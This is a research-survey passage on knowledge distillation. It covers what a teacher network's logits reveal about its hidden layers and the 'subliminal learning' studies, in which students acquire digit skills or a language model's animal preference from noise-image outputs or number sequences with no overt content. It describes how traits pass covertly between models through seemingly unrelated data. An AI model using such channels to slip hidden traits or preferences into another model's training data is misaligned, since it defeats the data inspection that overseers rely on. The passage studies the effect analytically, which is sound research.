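Mean CCA can also miss a mismatch. Rotating a network's activations by 45° in one direction and the rows of W by 45° in the other leaves both perfectly correlated with the originals but changes the network's predictions. Nielsen and colleagues therefore also applied the matrix L⁻¹L′ from the identifiability proof to the student's activations and measured how far the result was from the teacher's. The average distance on SUB was 3,100 for the KL students, 10 for the absolute-logit students and 1.6 for the squared-logit students. These distances depend on the scale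 of the activations, so they are not comparable across datasets.

The experiments are less direct evidence about KL divergence than they seem. On the synthetic data and SUB, the students trained on logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from their teachers than the students trained on KL divergence did. Some of the difference may therefore come from how well each loss trained the student, rather than from hidden layers differing when outputs are equally close. On CIFAR-100 the gap is smaller, and even the students trained on logits remained well short of a perfect match.

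Matching every logit can also be a disadvantage. A teacher's ranking of very unlikely classes may be mostly noise, which a student trained on logits would learn to copy. Such a student also needs more hidden units. On SUB, KL students matched the teacher's class accuracy with three units, while students trained on logits needed at least six. The KL students' attribute accuracy stayed very low at every width, but the attribute accuracy of students trained on logits improved as their last hidden layer widened.

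### Different widths and earlier layers

Most of these results compare last hidden layers of equal width, but the bound on canonical correlations also holds when the widths differ. It shows how much a narrow student must lose. If the student has d′ hidden units and the teacher has more, then

δ² ≥ μ_{d′+1} + … + μ_d,

where the μᵢ are now the eigenvalues of the average of zzᵀ for the teacher's centred logits z. However long it trains, the student cannot get closer to the teacher's logits than this. If the teacher's logits vary little in their weakest directions, a much narrower student can still come close.

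No comparable guarantee covers earlier layers. One could add a thousand units to an early layer that record the colour of every pixel in part of the image, and set all their outgoing weights to zero. All later activations and logits would stay the same, but the early layer would hold information that its counterpart in the original network might lack. Any theorem about earlier layers would have to rule out such additions, for example by assuming something about how training uses the units. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

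## Passing information from one network to another through logits

In early work on distillation, Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana (2014) and Hinton and colleagues (2015) found that a student network could become more accurate by learning from a teacher network's outputs than from the labels alone.

The label "cat" gives only the correct class, while a teacher network's probabilities of 0.88 for cat, 0.12 for dog and 0.006 for truck also show that the image looks more like a dog than a truck. A temperature of 4 softens these probabilities to 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15, so the wrong classes count for more in the student network's loss.

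A student can pick up more than such similarities between classes. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) gave points in a plane random labels from three classes, so that there was no pattern to learn, and trained a teacher to memorise them all. They then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the other 40%. Students trained on the labels got about 30% right, which is roughly chance, while students trained on the teacher's softened probabilities got about 50% right.

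A teacher's logits for some inputs constrain its logits for others. For example, a linear teacher with two classes computes a single score, w · x, where x has d numbers. Each score gives one linear equation for the d weights in w, whereas a label gives only the sign of w · x. The scores for d linearly independent inputs therefore determine w, and so the teacher's answer for every other input.

Behrens and Zdeborová saw the same effect in a small transformer that had memorised 3,830 sums modulo 113. Students trained on enough of these sums at a temperature of 10 got all the other memorised sums right, but they did only as well as the teacher on sums it had never seen. At a temperature of 0.1, the softened probabilities are almost the same as labels, and the students' results no longer depended on the teacher.

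### Matching hidden layers instead

A classifier with few classes discards most dimensions of its last hidden layer, so some methods train the student to match the teacher's hidden activations as well as its logits. *Class-aware Information for Logit-based Knowledge Distillation* (2022) attributes this approach to FitNets and identifies its main drawback as the extra computation and memory it requires. The layers of the two networks usually differ in size, so the method needs additional layers to convert between them.

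Most methods that train a student on a teacher's hidden activations also keep the losses on the outputs. In *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained most of the student, its lower layers, only on the teacher's hidden activations. They trained the layers above on the labels and stopped that gradient before it reached the lower layers. They tested four pairs of teacher and student on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Accuracy was up to 15% higher than with standard methods, and the largest relative gains were on Tiny ImageNet.

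The choice of teacher layers mattered a great deal. Cooper and colleagues scored each layer on how well it separated the classes, how much variation it kept within each class, and how widely it spaced the images relative to the size of their activations. In the convolutional teachers, the score peaked before the final layers, which separate the classes better but keep less variation within them, as in the tunnel that Masarczyk and colleagues described. When they used the usual layers, at the end of each stage of the network, and no losses on the outputs, training failed in six of twelve cases. But in two other cases, the usual layers gave better results than the highest-scoring layers.

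These results do not measure how much information the logits lack. One of the losses Cooper and colleagues removed was the ordinary loss on the labels, which conveys nothing about the teacher. Some of the improvement may therefore come from no longer training the same weights on conflicting objectives. Their other output loss was a KL divergence, which preserves less information from the teacher's last hidden layer than a logit distance does.

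### Learning digits from outputs that stand for no class

Hinton and colleagues had found that a student could learn to recognise the digit 3 from a teacher's logits for images of other digits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, removed much more. Their student saw no handwritten digits and no class logits, but it still learned to classify digits. The experiment has four steps:

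1. Create a network with 13 outputs, of which ten are the digit classes and three stand for nothing. Make two copies with the same random starting weights, one as the teacher and one as the student.
2. Train the teacher on MNIST, using only its ten class logits in the loss.
3. Show both networks images of random noise, and train the student to match the teacher's three extra logits.
4. Test the student on real digits, using its ten class logits.

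Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this with 100 random seeds and two hidden layers of 256 units. The students averaged 55.3% accuracy, ranging from 26.3% to 76.0%, while guessing would give about 10%. The students matched the extra logits after a softmax, which removes any common offset, so each noise image gave them only two independent numbers.

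Let W_c be the ten rows of the output weights that belong to the digits and W_e the three extra rows. Leaving out constants, the class logits are W_c h and the extra logits are W_e h, where h is the last hidden layer. Training the teacher gives W_e no gradient, so it keeps its starting values. But training changes h to separate the digits, and the extra logits change with it. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) estimates that a teacher's three extra logits hold about 1.9 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit. By Fano's inequality, a classifier given only these logits could be right at most 78.5% of the time.

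The shared starting weights explain how the student benefits. Let Δ be the change in all the teacher's weights during training, and let J hold the derivatives of the extra logits with respect to the weights at the starting point. If Δ is small, the teacher's extra logits differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step on the squared difference then moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ, and

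Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever images the two networks receive. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this result for one small step. If the networks start from different weights, their extra logits also differ for reasons unrelated to what the teacher learned, and the argument no longer holds.

Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for matching the extra logits with the gradient for classifying digits over many steps. The cosine between them was positive at 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075. When they removed the part of each update that would have helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10.1%. These students still matched the teacher's extra logits about as closely as before, so a close match does not by itself produce a network that can classify digits.

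The student also has to change more than the constant added to each unit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student's accuracy stays near 10% when training adjusts only these constants.

### The same information with and without transfer

A network's outputs can contain information about its hidden layer that another network cannot use. For example, suppose a network receives one number x and has two hidden units, h₁ = v₁x and h₂ = v₂x. Its class score is h₁ + h₂, its extra output is h₁, and the correct answer is "yes" when x is positive. The teacher and student both start with v₁ = v₂ = 0, and training changes only these two weights.

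Suppose training brings both of the teacher's weights to 1, so its class score is 2x. Its extra output is x, and a student that learns to match it ends with v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0. The student's class score is then x, which gives the right answer for every input, although the student has never seen a label. Now suppose the student's class score is h₂ − h₁. The student receives the same extra outputs and learns the same weights, but its score is −x, so it is always wrong. In both cases, a probe trained with labels on the extra output would be 100% accurate, because the extra output determines the answer.

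Chauhan and Shah looked for the same difference in trained networks by varying the teacher's learning rate, which controls how far its weights move at each step.

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.0003 | 94.3% | 54.3% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

The teacher was as accurate at a learning rate of 0.01 as at 0.0003, and its extra logits held almost as much information about the digit (an estimated 1.79 bits, compared with 1.84), but at 0.01 the student learned nothing about digits.

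Other students were trained on the average of the extra logits from several teachers with different initialisations. In these runs, student accuracy fell from 64.3% with one teacher to 19.8% with five, although the averaged logits still held about 1.84 bits. The estimates are uncertain by a few tenths of a bit, too little to explain either drop.

### Which weights the networks must share

Two networks with the same initialisation start with the same weights in every layer. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) tested which of these shared weights matter by giving one part of the student new random weights at a time.

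| Part of the student with new weights | Effect on digit accuracy |
|---|---|
| One or both hidden layers | Lower, but recovers with enough extra outputs |
| Extra rows, W_e | Falls sharply |
| Class rows, W_c | Falls to chance, however many extra outputs there are |

The last result follows from symmetry. The student's training never changes its class rows, so if they are random, any assignment of the rows to the ten digits is equally likely. Average accuracy is therefore 10%, even if the student has copied the teacher's hidden layer perfectly, though a single student can score above 20% by chance.

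The student's hidden layers can differ in design from the teacher's. Students with one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher learned digits if they shared its output weights, and so did a convolutional student. Brockers and colleagues explain that the extra logits reveal the part of h that lies in the space spanned by the rows of W_e, and a student can learn to reproduce that part from scratch. With m random extra rows and d hidden units, this space contains on average a fraction m/d of the squared length of a class's row. For 256 hidden units, that is 4% with ten extra outputs and 50% with 128.

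Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, reach a different conclusion, that a shared initialisation is a strict prerequisite. Their theory follows one student step on a noise image and works out how it changes the class logits for a digit:

Δz ≈ −c MMᵀg, with M = W_c K W_eᵀ.

Here g is the gradient of the digit loss with respect to the class logits, c is a positive constant, and K describes how a step on the noise image changes h for the digit. Since g · Δz = −c‖Mᵀg‖², to first order the step cannot increase the digit loss. The rank of M is at most the number of extra outputs, which helps explain why adding more outputs improves the student.

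The derivation assumes that the teacher and student have the same derivatives, which is true when they start from the same weights. It therefore shows that a shared initialisation is enough for the first step to help, but not that it is necessary. Brockers and colleagues also trained students with new hidden layers, and the results suggest that a shared initialisation is not necessary. However, sharing the hidden layers makes a large difference when there are only a few extra outputs, so both groups could observe failures in that case.

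Chauhan and Shah give the hidden layers a larger role. They moved the teacher's starting weights away from the student's in small steps and found a correlation of 0.98 between student accuracy and the CKA of the two hidden layers. But each step also changed the output weights, so this experiment cannot show which change mattered. Accuracy fell from 64.3% to 9.3% when they replaced all of the student's output weights, and to 38.0% when they replaced only the extra rows. These results agree with those of Brockers and colleagues. The student's hidden layer has to become similar to the teacher's in the directions that the class rows use, but it doesn't have to start out similar in those directions.

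CKA also predicted the students' accuracy less reliably than the correlation suggests. As the starting weights moved apart, accuracy had fallen about halfway by the time CKA reached 0.85. In the experiment with learning rates, accuracy was already at chance when CKA was 0.89.

Even a student that shares all of the teacher's starting weights can fail to learn from it. As Brockers and colleagues widened the last hidden layer, the student's accuracy rose and then collapsed, even though the teacher stayed accurate. In very wide layers, noise in the gradients turned the student's extra rows away from the teacher's. Holding those rows fixed made the decline much slower.

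### Alignment in the direction that carries a trait

In *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models*, Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues (2025) propose that transfer depends on alignment in the directions that encode a trait. They trained a small version of BERT, the teacher, to predict two unrelated labels for artificial sentences. The public label recorded whether two words were the same, and the private label was a pseudorandom function of the words. Students learned to match the teacher's logits for the public label only. The researchers then probed the students' last hidden layer for the private label, which guessing would get right half the time. The same probe on the teacher was 71.9% accurate.

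| Student's starting weights | Distillation data | Overall CKA | CKA in the private-label direction | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the trained teacher | Same | 0.979 | 0.630 | 73.6% |
| Copy of the trained teacher | Different | 0.975 | 0.608 | 71.8% |
| New, first seed | Same | 0.845 | 0.241 | 62.0% |
| New, second seed | Same | 0.922 | 0.207 | 63.3% |
| New | Different | 0.974 | 0.248 | 70.0% |

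Okatan and colleagues conclude that students initialized from new seeds resist transfer even when overall CKA is above 0.9. The second seed fits this conclusion, which is plausible because CKA can miss a direction with little variance. But the experiment is weak evidence about what passes through logits. The students in the first two rows began as copies of the trained teacher, so they encoded the private label before distillation. Their high scores show that they kept this information, not that they learned it from the public logits.

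The last row is also hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation. The student in that row was nearly as good a source of the private label as the copies, although its alignment in the private-label direction was as low as the other new students'.

The way Okatan and colleagues measured alignment may explain this. They found the direction in the teacher that best predicts the private label, then applied the same weights to the student's units. Because hidden units have no fixed order across initialisations, a new student could encode the private label perfectly in another direction and still get a low score. The idea that transfer depends on particular directions fits the digit experiments well, but most of the evidence for it comes from those experiments, in which the output weights define the directions.

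### Transfer between language models

Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments on language models. They prompted a teacher to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student on those sequences. The student then preferred owls more often, although the sequences had no references to owls. Preferences did not transfer reliably between different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5.

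In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found weaker transfer between models that share much less. They used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, which let them vary the initialisation separately from the training data. They counted a student as a success if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The controls had learned from numbers written by a model without the preference.

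| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median increase among successes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initialisation, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
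| OLMo, different initialisation, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

A shared initialisation is therefore not necessary for language models, although transfer was far stronger when teacher and student were the same model. In OLMo, sharing the training text helped more than sharing the initialisation. Brockers and colleagues suggest that the output weights for different tokens could serve as the extra rows and the class rows. A preference might then pass between separately trained models if their output weights are related in similar ways. Comparisons between whole models cannot test this, because every layer changes at once.

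Tang and colleagues also trained students directly on a teacher's next-token probabilities, using text that did not mention the animal. In one version, the loss covered only the teacher's ten most probable tokens at each position. Removing the names of ten animals from both models' outputs sharply reduced the transfer of a preference for bears, but some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model. The remaining tokens may include words related to bears, so this result does not prove that the preference passed through unrelated tokens.
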